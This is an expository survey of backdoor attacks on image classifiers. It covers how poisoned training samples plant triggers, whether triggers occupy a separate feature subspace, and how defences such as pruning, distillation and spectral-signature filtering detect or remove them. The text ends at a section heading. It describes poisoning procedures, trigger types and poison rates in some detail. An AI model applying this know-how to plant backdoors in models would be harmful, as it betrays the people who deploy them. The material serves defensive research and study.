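# Backdoor triggers as shortcut features, and the idea of a separate backdoor subspace

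## How a backdoor is planted and how a network represents an input

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. A backdoor is a second behaviour hidden in those weights. The network works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan", including Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the problem.

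*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first such attack on image classifiers. The paper describes the risk of outsourcing, where a company without the hardware to train a network pays someone else to train one, or downloads a finished one, and checks it on its own test images. The check misses the backdoor because none of those images carries the trigger. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data, since large collections come from the web and nobody inspects every item.

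A common geometric explanation of backdoors is that training on the attacker's examples teaches the network an easy rule linking the trigger to the chosen output. The trigger then shifts the network's internal representation of an image away from where its content would put it, along a few directions that ordinary images don't use. If this explanation is right, a defender who finds those directions could delete them and keep the rest of the network.

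### A standard attack

Much of the research uses small image collections, often CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including horse, ship and dog. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the standard attack on it. The attacker picks a target class, such as dog, and a trigger, such as a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels. He selects a few per cent of the training images at random, pastes the patch into a corner of each, and changes their labels to dog. These are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poison rate. The victim then trains on the mixture without changing the network's design or the training procedure. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used comparison of attacks and defences, covers poison rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, or 50 to 5,000 CIFAR-10 training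 images.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly, and the attacker wants it to stay where it would have been without him. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive his chosen output. Turner and colleagues write it as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

where f is the network, T is the operation that adds the trigger to an image x, and y is the true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that already belong to the target class, because a working network would call a dog a dog with or without the patch.

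Besides the patch, three other types of trigger recur:

- A patch covers a small region of the image.
- A blended pattern covers the whole image faintly. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give the formula (1 − a)x + aτ, where τ is the pattern and a is a small number. With a = 0.2, the ratio in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120.
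- An image warp bends the picture slightly and pastes nothing onto it.
- An input-dependent trigger takes a different form on each image.

Labelling schemes vary as well:

- With one target class, every poisoned sample gets the same new label.
- In an all-to-all attack, a poisoned sample of class i gets the label i + 1, so the output still depends on what the image shows.
- With unchanged labels, often called a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger and leaves the labels as they were.

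Reese and colleagues also built networks with class-conditional triggers, which change the output only for images of one class. Because the patch alone doesn't determine the label, the network has to combine it with the content of the image. This makes it harder to describe the trigger as a simple override.

### Shortcuts

The idea of an easy rule comes from work unrelated to attackers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some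 hospitals than at others, the network could use the hospital to predict the diagnosis fairly well without learning much about pneumonia.

A trigger is a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose. For example, a poisoned training image might show a horse with a patch in the corner and carry the label "dog", which nothing about the horse explains. The network could memorise each poisoned sample separately, but the rule "patch means dog" fits all of them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues observed in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that networks learn this rule within a few passes over the data. Unlike the hospital token, which was present in the ordinary test scans and raised the network's score there, the trigger is absent from ordinary test images, so it can't be detected from the score.

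Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, make the link to Geirhos and colleagues explicit. They suggest that a backdoored network in effect learns two tasks with little in common, one from the content of images and one from the trigger, so it need not represent clean and poisoned images alike. That would explain why some defences can look for poisoned samples as a separate cluster. Qi and colleagues offer this as a heuristic, though, and confirming it requires measuring the representations.

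### Feature vectors and shifts

A classifier splits into two parts. The feature extractor, φ, turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x) = (z₁, …, z_d), the feature vector. All such vectors lie in the feature space, which has d dimensions; 512 is a typical figure for a small image network. The output layer then computes one score per class,

scores = W φ(x) + b,

where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b is a list of constants. The highest score wins. One can also cut the network at an earlier layer and call the activations there the feature vector, but then the part after the cut is no longer linear.

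A toy network with three features and three classes illustrates the rest. Its b is zero, and the rows of its W are (1, 0, 0) for horse, (0, 1, 0) for ship and (0, 0, 2) for dog. The target class is dog.

| Input | Feature vector | Horse score | Ship score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse with trigger | (4, 2, 3) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ship | (1, 5, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
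| Ship with trigger | (1, 4, 3) | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | (1, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The shift is the feature vector with the trigger minus the feature vector without it:

s(x) = φ(T(x)) − φ(x).

The shift is (4, 2, 3) − (4, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 3) for the horse and (0, −1, 3) for the ship. Because the output layer is linear, a shift s adds W s to the scores for any image. The horse's shift adds 0 to the horse score, 1 to the ship score and 6 to the dog score. So a single fixed shift, if it is large enough, can make the network classify images from every class as the target.

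A direction is a vector of length one. Dividing a vector v by its length gives its direction, u = v / |v|. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The backdoor direction is the average shift divided by its length. Here the average of the two shifts is (0, 0, 3), so the backdoor direction is (0, 0, 1). Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compute the shift for each image and then average the shifts, while Abad and colleagues subtract the mean clean vector from the mean triggered vector. The two calculations give the same result if both means cover the same images.

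### Projection, subspace and cosine similarity

The projection of a vector v onto a direction u is the part of v that lies along u,

(v · u) u,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up. Projecting the horse's shift (0, 1, 3) onto (0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 3) and leaves a remainder of (0, 1, 0).

A subspace is the set of all vectors a₁u₁ + … + aₖuₖ made by scaling and adding given directions u₁, …, uₖ. The directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the plane of all vectors (0, a₁, a₂), which contains both shifts in the example. When the directions are at right angles, as here, a vector's projection onto the subspace is the sum of its projections onto each direction, so (4, 2, 3) projects to (0, 2, 3).

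Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|).

The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. The two shifts have a dot product of 8 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine is 8/(√10 × √10) = 0.8. Each shift has a cosine of about 0.95 with the backdoor direction. Squaring that cosine gives 0.9, the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the backdoor direction.

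Cosine similarity depends heavily on which vectors are compared. The feature vectors of the horse before and after the trigger have a cosine similarity of 0.81, which sounds like a small change, yet the label has flipped. In d dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.04 when d is 512. Unrelated directions are therefore nearly perpendicular by default, so a cosine close to zero between a backdoor direction and a natural feature is weaker evidence of a special arrangement than it seems.

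### Four claims in one picture

A backdoor subspace, in the full sense, is a small set of directions that contains the shifts and that natural features leave unused. The idea combines four claims:

1. Triggered inputs shift consistently, whatever the image shows.
2. The shifts lie in few directions compared with the dimension of the feature space.
3. Natural features do not use those directions.
4. Removing the directions removes the backdoor.

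Each can hold without the others, so the question for every case below is how it fares on each of the four.

Abad and colleagues make consistency checkable by requiring that, for most inputs, the cosine between the shift and the backdoor direction exceed some sizeable threshold. The check is necessary because averaging nearly always produces a direction, even when the shifts disagree. For example, the shifts (3, 0) and (−3, 0.2) average to (0, 0.1), which scales up to (0, 1), but neither shift points close to that direction.

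Shifts can be confined to a few directions without being consistent, and the reverse is also possible. An all-to-all backdoor on ten classes might move each class in its own direction; ten directions out of 512 is few, but the classes share no common shift. Conversely, every shift might have a cosine of 0.5 with the average shift, which is a clear common tendency, while the remaining three quarters of its squared length is scattered over hundreds of other directions. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) makes an early, related claim that triggered inputs lie on a hyperplane, meaning here that certain coordinates of the feature vector take fixed values. The invented network fits that description, since every triggered input in the table has a 3 in third place. But the condition concerns where triggered inputs end up and leaves the other coordinates free, so it does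 not by itself confine the shifts to a few directions.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) defines what a class naturally uses, which the claim about natural features depends on. For each class, an optimiser gives every coordinate of the feature vector a weight between 0 and 1, so that the classifier does well on the part the weights keep and badly on the part they discard. The kept parts of the class's clean images span its intrinsic subspace. On the strictest reading of the claim, the backdoor direction should be at right angles to the intrinsic subspace of every class.

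The invented network passes the first two tests but fails this one. Its clean dog is at (1, 1, 3), so the trigger only imitates a dog. A network with a fourth feature and a dog row of (0, 0, 2, 2) could pass if real dogs raised the third feature and the trigger raised the fourth. In both networks the backdoor direction raises the dog score, as it must for the attack to work. One therefore has to look at where clean dogs lie, because overlap with the target class's row of W doesn't show whether a network passes.

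*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses an idealised two-class problem in which the trigger adds a fixed vector to the input. It tracks the cosine between that vector and the difference between the classes, measured relative to the noise in the data. If the trigger already points towards the target class, a strong enough one fools even a network trained on clean data, and the paper does not count this as a backdoor. Its main results assume that the cosine is zero. This assumption applies to the trigger as it enters the network, and a trained feature extractor may still map the trigger onto features that natural images use, so the analysis does not settle whether a trained network represents the trigger in a separate subspace.

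It may also be hard to separate triggers from "natural" features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature. For example, pasting deer antlers onto other CIFAR-10 images makes a classifier more likely to predict "deer", even if no one poisoned its training data. A trigger may have a direction of its own, but so may antlers, so finding such a direction would not show that an attacker had planted a backdoor.

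For removal, Karayalçin and colleagues use weight orthogonalisation, which edits the weight matrices so that they can no longer write along a direction r of length one:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W.

W stands for any matrix that writes into the features, and rᵀ is r written as a row. With r = (0, 0, 1), an output of (4, 2, 3) becomes (4, 2, 0), and the invented network classifies the triggered horse as a horse again. Removing the direction also turns the clean dog into (1, 1, 0), so the network can no longer recognise dogs. Removal can therefore succeed where the directions are shared, but it lowers clean accuracy. Steering is a gentler intervention that adds the direction to the activations or subtracts it while the model runs, without changing the weights.

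Removal can also fail when the shifts are consistent. A shift with a cosine of 0.95 to the backdoor direction still has about a tenth of its squared length orthogonal to that direction, and if later weights amplify this remainder strongly enough, the backdoor still works after the edit. Reese and colleagues list complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a defender who has lowered the attack success rate still cannot be certain that the model is clean.

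## How training turns a trigger into a shortcut: a study of fourteen attacks

Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels of a batch of examples. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass over the whole training set is called an epoch.

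A toy network shows why this method picks up a trigger quickly. Its three features are evidence for the image's own class, evidence for the target class, and the trigger:

own-class score = 4z₁

target score = 4z₂ + w z₃

A clean horse has the feature vector (1, 0, 0) and scores 4 for its own class and 0 for the target. Adding the trigger changes the vector to (1, 0, 1) and raises the target score to w, so the backdoor works once w exceeds 4.

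Suppose w starts at zero. With the usual logistic loss, a poisoned horse labelled "dog" has a loss of log(1 + e^(4 − w)), which is 4.02 at w = 0, 0.69 at w = 4 and 0.02 at w = 8. Every poisoned sample pushes w upwards, because the trigger looks the same in all of them and always comes with the target label. Clean images have a zero in third place, so w doesn't affect their scores and they never push it back down. Raising w from 0 to 8 therefore leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Training strengthens natural features less consistently, because horses differ in pose, colour and background, and each variation appears in only some of the images.

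### The race between trigger and natural features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat training as a race. In their model each image contains one of K natural features, and the trigger replaces a patch of background. If the natural features have length one and only a small share of the images is poisoned, the training time for each, up to constants and logarithms, is

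natural features: K

trigger: n / (m|v|³),

where n is the number of training images, m the number of poisoned samples and |v| the length of the trigger vector. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, a trigger of length one takes 20 units of time. With 100 natural features the trigger wins easily, 20 against 100. With only five it loses, 20 against 5, unless it is stronger; doubling its length cuts its time to 2.5. So the theory doesn't predict that a network always learns the trigger first. It also assumes a two-layer network and a trigger at right angles to every natural feature, so it can't serve as evidence that networks keep the two apart.

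Clean images also help the backdoor by ruling out other explanations of the poisoned labels. A network that saw only poisoned samples, all labelled "dog", could fit them by answering "dog" to everything. In experiments on language models and an image classifier, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor, while mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format plants it reliably. Li and Liu found a similar pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the number of poisoned samples fixed at 100, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images raised the attack success rate from below 1 per cent to 79 per cent. Part of that increase may come from additional training steps, because an epoch on the larger set contains more of them.

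In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured early learning on real attacks and built a defence on the results. They poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case the average loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the poisoned samples' loss was almost zero after two epochs. Discarding the samples with low loss doesn't work well, because some poisoned samples keep a high loss and many clean images have a low one after about 20 epochs. The defence therefore holds losses near a threshold early in training, so that only the fastest-learned samples fall below it. It isolates the 1 per cent of samples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to unlearn them.

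*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several later defences that refine this method. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) confirms that some clean samples end up with losses as low as those of poisoned samples. It addresses this by deliberately training a strongly backdoored network and using it to pick out the poisoned samples.

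This evidence supports describing a trigger as a shortcut, but it concerns only when the network learns the trigger. The network could learn it just as early by mapping it onto features that natural images already use.

### Overruling or replacing the natural features

In the toy network, the trigger outweighs the evidence for a horse but doesn't remove it. In another network, the trigger could replace the natural features, so that the evidence for a horse disappears. Both networks would output "dog", but their feature vectors would differ.

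| | Overruling | Replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered feature vector | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity to the clean vector | 0.71 | 0 |
| Shift | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Weight w needed | more than 4 | more than 0 |
| Vector after deleting the third feature | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The idea of a separate backdoor subspace fits overruling well, because the whole shift lies along the trigger's direction and deleting that direction restores the representation of the clean horse. It fits replacing badly, since half of the shift's squared length lies along a natural feature. The shift would also differ between classes, because the trigger would remove different evidence from each. Deleting the trigger's direction would then leave the network with no evidence to classify.

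The cosine similarity of 0.71 depends on the scale of the trigger feature. If the trigger raised this feature only to 0.2 and w were 25, the target score would be 5, which is higher than the horse score, and the similarity would be 0.98.

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for why poisoned samples often form separate clusters, and these roughly match the two cases. The first is a dominant trigger signal. To move a poisoned sample out of its own class, the network learns a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, which is overruling with a large w. The second is the separate shortcut rule described earlier, which ignores the content of the image. This rule doesn't require the network to keep the content in the feature vector, so it allows replacing. Qi and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary, and the toy network supports both, since with w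 = 12 it has a dominant signal and a rule that ignores the horse.

A measurement by Li and Liu on CIFAR-10 gives some evidence for overruling. They took the feature vectors of clean and triggered test images, found the main direction along which these vary, and computed each vector's cosine with it. The vectors of most clean target-class images pointed one way, while those of most other clean images and most triggered images pointed the opposite way. Along this direction, most triggered images stay on the side of their original class even though the network assigns them to the target. But the trigger may have removed natural evidence along other directions.

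### Two stages of training

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 attacks and 12 defences to find out why defences that stop one attack fail against another. They describe training on poisoned data as two tasks, with the network learning the backdoor first and ordinary classification afterwards.

In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. With the BadNets patch, the attack success rate had already reached 100 per cent after 10 epochs, when clean accuracy was 71 per cent. By epoch 100, clean accuracy was 94 per cent and the attack still succeeded every time. The pattern held for all 13 attacks for which they tabulate both stages. At epoch 10, the attack success rate was between 93 and 100 per cent, and clean accuracy was between 68 and 82 per cent.

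They also separated the stages completely, training one network on the poisoned set for 10 epochs and then on clean images alone for 100 epochs. Its clean accuracy reached 91 per cent, and its attack success rate stayed at 100 per cent. The toy network behaves the same way, since clean images never change w.

Zhang and colleagues explain this persistence with a linear approximation. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. The network's output on a triggered input x is then approximately

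f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If the weight change during the clean stage is at right angles to ∇f, the last term is zero and the backdoor survives untouched. The conclusion follows directly from the assumption, so everything depends on whether real networks come close to meeting it.

The approximation is also doubtful. It holds for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) trained wider and wider networks on a sequence of tasks and found that the weights still changed substantially at widths beyond those used in practice. The theorem may therefore explain why backdoors persist, but it doesn't prove that they persist in ResNet-18.

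### What an angle of 72 degrees means

To measure what they call orthogonality, Zhang and colleagues take a batch of 1,024 poisoned samples and a batch of 1,024 clean ones. They compute the average gradient of the loss for each batch, g_b and g_c, and report the angle between them:

orthogonality = arccos( g_b · g_c / (|g_b| |g_c|) ).

For BadNets, the angle was 72 degrees at epoch 10 and 79 degrees at epoch 100. Zhang and colleagues treat an angle of about 70 degrees as orthogonal for a deep network, citing *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), a study of networks that learn several ordinary tasks one after another.

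BadNets is the most favourable case, as the only attack above 70 degrees at epoch 10. By epoch 100, seven of the 13 attacks had passed 70 degrees. The composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, had the lowest angle, at 43 degrees.

The two gradients are 72 degrees apart, which is a heavy overlap compared with random directions in the same space. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0003 in magnitude, which puts them within a fiftieth of a degree of 90. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.3, roughly a thousand times as large. Because it is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on poisoned samples tends to lower it on clean ones too.

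In a network trained only on clean data, the angles were 31 and 42 degrees at the two stages, presumably between two batches of clean images. The much larger angles of 72 and 79 degrees show that poisoned samples change the weights quite differently from clean images. The composite attack's angles were 40 and 43 degrees, so it barely differs from the clean network at the later stage.

The angle also depends on the network. When Zhang and colleagues attacked smaller networks with BadNets, the final angle was 60 degrees with four convolutional layers, 69 with six and 76 with eight, although the attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time in each. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* reports a similar trend without any backdoor, in which the gradients of different tasks are closer to perpendicular in wider networks. Replacing ResNet-18's usual activation function with a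 smoother one, Softplus, lowered the final angle to 47 degrees, but the attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time, so a backdoor can work without nearly perpendicular gradients.

More importantly for a backdoor subspace, these are angles between gradients, which live in the space of weights and not in the feature space. For one linear output layer and two samples, the relation is simple:

cosine of the gradients = cosine of the errors × cosine of the feature vectors,

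where a sample's error is the list of changes in the loss with each class score. Two gradients can thus be perpendicular because the samples produce unrelated errors, even if their feature vectors coincide.

Gradients can also be non-orthogonal when the trigger has a feature entirely to itself, as it does in the toy network. Suppose w starts at zero and the clean batch contains equal numbers of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with their correct labels. The poisoned gradient over the three weights points along (1, 0, −1), because fitting a poisoned horse means lowering the weight for its own class and raising w. The average clean gradient points along (−1, −1, 0). The angle between these gradients is 120 degrees, even though the trigger direction is at 90 degrees to both natural features. Gradient angles help explain why clean training doesn't erase a backdoor, but finding out which features the trigger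 uses requires measuring the features themselves.

### Linearity

Zhang and colleagues also measure linearity. They use Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the parts that produced it, to rank neurons by how much they contribute when the network processes poisoned samples. They call the top 3 per cent the compromised sub-network. They then add random noise to its inputs and fit a straight-line relation between the changes in input and output at each layer. The score is R², the share of the output changes that the fitted relation explains, so 1 means perfectly linear.

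BadNets scored 0.99 at both stages, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for the clean network. Seven of the 13 attacks scored above 0.9 at epoch 100, and the other six scored between 0.68 and 0.88.

The high scores probably come from the activation function. ResNet-18 uses ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. If the trigger drives a neuron's input far above zero, a little noise never pushes it back to the bend at zero, so the neuron's response looks perfectly linear. Zhang and colleagues give essentially the same explanation. If this is right, a high score is evidence of a dominant trigger signal, as in the first of Qi and colleagues' explanations, but it doesn't show whether natural images use the same neurons.

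### How the defences fare

If the backdoor occupies its own part of the network, a defender should be able to remove that part easily. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that removal methods would work best against attacks with large gradient angles. Two of these methods are fine-pruning, which removes neurons thought to serve the backdoor and retrains the rest, and neural attention distillation (NAD), which retrains the network to imitate the internal attention patterns of a cleaner teacher network. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results. All seven attacks succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time before treatment.

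| Attack | Final angle | Linearity | Attack success after fine-pruning | Attack success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 79° | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| Lira (generated faint noise) | 73° | 1.00 | 60% | 100% |
| SIG (faint wave pattern) | 72° | 0.77 | 79% | 96% |
| WaNet (image warp) | 65° | 0.82 | 2% | 1% |
| Instagram (photo filter) | 62° | 0.82 | 1% | 2% |
| Reflection (blended reflection) | 61° | 0.88 | 100% | 99% |
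| Composite (ordinary features) | 43° | 0.68 | 91% | 94% |

As predicted, the two attacks with the smallest angles survived both treatments. But Lira and SIG also survived, despite angles above 70 degrees, while the warp and the photo filter nearly disappeared at 65 and 62 degrees. Lira also had a perfect linearity score, so low linearity can't explain its survival. Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences are particularly vulnerable to attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. The results support this for the extreme cases, but in the middle of the range neither score reliably predicts how well removal will work.

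Linearity is better at predicting whether a defender can recognise a backdoored network from its weights. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 poisoned networks for each of three triggers and tested whether a classifier could tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 1 for the patch trigger and 0.62 for the warp, which had lower linearity.

When the trigger worked on only one class, the angle for the same patch fell from about 79 degrees to between 47 and 50. The network has to combine such a trigger with the content of the image, so the backdoor should share more of the network with ordinary classification. The degree of overlap seems to depend on the rule the network learns from the attacker's labels, which counts against any general claim that backdoors are separate from natural features.

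### A hyperplane in the feature space

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* looks at the features directly. Its formula for the hypothesised hyperplane of triggered inputs is

H = { a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t }.

Here a is a feature vector, m is a mask that selects certain coordinates, t gives their fixed values, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If m selects the third coordinate and t has a 1 there, both (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) lie on H, so the hypothesis is compatible with both overruling and replacing.

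The supporting observation comes from ResNet-18 networks backdoored with six different attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers plotted the features of each network's last convolutional layer along three axes. Two axes were the main directions of variation among clean training images. The third was the overall size of the activations in the 3 per cent of neurons most important to the backdoor. Most triggered inputs had similar values on the third axis, so they formed a flat sheet, while clean inputs did not.

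The picture is suggestive, but the pattern comes partly from the choice of axes. The researchers picked the neurons on the third axis because they respond to the trigger, so we would expect triggered and clean inputs to differ there. Points at the same height can also have different neuron values, since (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5.

After estimating the mask, the researchers got better evidence by reversing the sign of the selected activations while the network ran. This cut the attack success rate to 0.26 per cent on average and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged, so the backdoor evidently depended on those activations. It is less certain that clean images don't use them, because a large network may stay accurate despite damage to many small sets of neurons. Later work on vision transformers tests single directions with similar interventions.

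### What theory proves about trigger strength

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes theoretically how strong a trigger has to be and what a classifier learns about it. The classifier is linear, and the two classes consist of images that form bell-shaped clouds around opposite means. The number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training samples. The attacker adds a trigger αv, with direction v and strength α, to some training samples and changes their labels. The trigger's strength at test time stays fixed.

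For the squared loss they prove that the weight the classifier gives to the trigger direction has, in the limit of large data, the form

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²),

with positive constants A, B and C. If all three equal 1, h rises to 0.5 at α = 1 and falls back to about 0.1 at α = 10. The attack success rate therefore peaks at a moderate training strength and then declines, while clean accuracy keeps improving. The toy network makes the reason visible. With a trigger feature of 1, bringing the loss down to 0.02 takes w = 8. With a trigger feature of 10 it takes only w = 0.8, and a test trigger of strength 1 then adds 0.8 to the target score, too little to beat the horse's 4. A very strong training trigger is so easy to fit that the network hardly needs to learn it.

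Seddik and Seddik use equal triggers in training and testing and ask how much stronger the trigger must be as poisoned samples become rarer. For a model with fixed features, reducing the poison rate a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can learn a new feature, the factor is only about 3.2, because the new feature becomes a detector for the trigger. The main proofs set this feature to the best possible trigger detector. When gradient descent learned the feature instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60 to 95 per cent of the maximum. This is a mathematical example of training creating a direction for the trigger, but the setting is unusually favourable because a straight line is enough to classify the clean data, so the extra feature isn't needed for anything else.

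Flynn and colleagues prove, again under squared loss, that the classifier gives most weight to a trigger of a given strength when it lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. Experiments with ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same tendency. Of their results, this one bears most closely on a separate subspace, because it implies that a backdoor forms most easily where natural images vary little, roughly as the idea of unused directions would predict. However, the proof assumes that the trigger is essentially perpendicular to the difference between the classes, which Flynn and colleagues justify partly by noting that almost all pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The theory also covers only triggers that add a fixed vector to the input, which excludes warps and photo filters because they change every image differently.

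## Finding poisoned training samples by the spread of their features

Two groups of researchers used feature vectors to find the poisoned samples in a training set so that a defender could clean it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, searched each class for a direction in which its samples were unusually spread out. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class into two clusters and tested whether one of them was poisoned.

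An attack mixes two populations under one label, and both methods rely on this. If the target class is dog, the samples labelled "dog" include real dogs as well as horses or ships with a patch. The network gives all of them the same output, but their feature vectors may still differ.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
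2. Group the samples by label and compute each one's feature vector at a chosen layer.
3. Centre each group by subtracting its mean vector from every vector in it.
4. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are those vectors.
5. Score each sample by its squared projection, ((φ(x) − mean) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each group, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples the defender expects.
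7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

To see why this can work, suppose that a share e of the samples with one label is poisoned. Let D be the gap between the two populations, meaning the mean feature vector of the poisoned samples minus that of the clean samples with the same label. The overall mean lies a fraction e of the way along this gap. Clean samples are therefore on average e|D| from it on one side, and poisoned samples (1 − e)|D| from it on the other. Averaging the squares gives the variance that the gap adds along D:

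(1 − e)(e|D|)² + e((1 − e)|D|)² = e(1 − e)|D|².

For example, suppose each population has a variance of 1 along the gap and 3 along the strongest natural direction, which might run from small dogs to large ones. The two directions are perpendicular, and the gap has length 5, so its squared length is 25.

| Poisoned share e | Variance along the gap | Variance along the natural direction | Poisoned mean's distance from overall mean | Clean mean's distance from overall mean |
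|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 3 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 3.25 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 7.25 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At e = 0.10 the gap adds 0.09 × 25 = 2.25, which is just enough to make it the strongest direction, and the poisoned samples get much higher scores than the clean ones. At e = 0.01 it adds only about 0.25, so the test picks the natural direction and removes unusually small or large dogs instead. The gap becomes the strongest direction once e exceeds about 0.088. At e = 0.50 the test easily finds the gap, but the scores are useless because both populations are equally far from the mean and squaring hides which side a sample is on.

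Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the populations if |D|² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each population in any direction. In the example σ² is 3, so at e = 0.10 the theorem applies when the gap has length at least 13.4. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with smaller gaps.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones in the target class. The triggers were a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. In each attack, they relabelled images from one class as another, such as planes as birds. They took the feature vectors from a late layer of a ResNet.

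The measurements can be used to check the formula. Adding 500 poisoned planes to the birds moved the mean feature vector by 6.19. The mean moves by e|D|, where e is 500/5,500, or 0.091, so the gap has a length of about 68, nearly as long as the average bird vector, at 79. A singular value is the square root of the summed squared projections along a direction. The formula predicts that the gap alone contributes about 1,450 to the largest one, which was measured at 1,613, compared with 1,194 for birds alone.

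These numbers also limit how much the birds themselves can vary along the gap. Variation within the two populations can account for at most about 700, well below the 1,194 along the birds' strongest direction. So the gap does not follow the main direction in which birds differ, but they may still vary considerably along it.

The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of 36 ResNet runs. The worst run left 57 out of 250, and the next worst left 24. These two runs also had the weakest backdoors, with attack success rates of 74 and 83 per cent before removal, which suggests that poisoned images separate more clearly when the network has learned the trigger well. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed between 92 and 93 per cent. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied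 it to raw pixels, so the separation they found comes from the learned features.

A class may also contain natural subgroups that look like two populations. The NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) include this objection, with the example of a "mammals" class that contains bears, dogs and cats. In one test, the published paper combines cats and dogs into a "pets" class. When the attacker labelled poisoned cars as pets, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. This only partly answers the objection, because cats and dogs are similar and so make a mild test case.

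### Too little poison, and too much

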